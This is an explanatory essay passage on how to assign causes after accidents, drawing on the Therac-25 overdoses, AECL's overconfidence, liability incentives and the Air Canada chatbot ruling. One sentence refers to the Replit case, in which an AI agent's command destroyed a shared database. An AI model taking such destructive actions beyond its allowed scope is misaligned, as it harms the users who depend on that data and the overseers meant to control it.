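A company that is overconfident about the cause of a failure can lose money by skipping a cheap repair. Suppose the company believes there is a 0.95 probability that its leading suspect is the cause. At 10 per repair, it expects to pay 15 if it repairs only that suspect and 20 if it repairs both, so it repairs only one. If the true probability is 0.7, its expected cost is 40, twice what it would have paid to repair both. AECL made a similar mistake when it treated a suspected switch as an established cause. Its confident claims also made the next overdose harder to recognise, an effect this calculation leaves out.

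### Should investigators look for a root cause?

Leveson and Turner argue that accidents usually result from many technical, human and organisational factors. They consider it unhelpful to blame an accident on "human error", since people are responsible for nearly every factor. They consider blaming "software error" almost as useless, because the only solutions would then be perfect software or no software at all. They recommend looking at all the contributing factors, because the next accident will probably not be identical to the last.

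Sidney Dekker, who studies safety and human error, argues that investigators construct a cause rather than find one. This is partly true, because investigators choose where in a chain of events to stop. In the Replit case, they could stop at the agent's command, the shared database or the decision to sell the product to beginners. But their choice doesn't affect whether changing one of these factors would have prevented the harm.

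After the Therac-25 accident in Hamilton, the consultant could recommend an independent safety check without knowing the cause. But AECL kept denying that its machine could overdose patients until Hager identified a sequence of keystrokes that produced the fault. Finding a precise cause was therefore useful, even though repairing only that cause would not have made the machine safe.

A stronger reason to name causes is that companies may not pay for safety unless they bear the cost of failures. In the example above, a repair that costs 40 prevents an expected loss of 70. If the company bears only 30 of the 100 that the failure costs, the repair saves it just 21, so it has no financial reason to make the repair. If it had to bear the whole loss, the repair would save it 70.

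This argument requires showing that the company could have prevented the harm, but not that it was the only or main cause. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, a tribunal rejected this claim and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$812. The customer didn't have to wait for an explanation of why the chatbot had given the wrong advice. Likewise, the FDA could demand a hardware interlock without first ranking the causes of the accidents.

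Punishing individuals can make causes harder to find. Hager reproduced the Tyler fault because the operator told him exactly what she had done. If she had expected to lose her job for typing too fast, she might have told him less, and the hospital might have kept using the machine. An investigation can protect people who describe honest mistakes and still hold a company responsible for ignoring known hazards. AECL had turned down repeated requests for an independent safety check, and one could criticise it for that without knowing which fault had caused each overdose.
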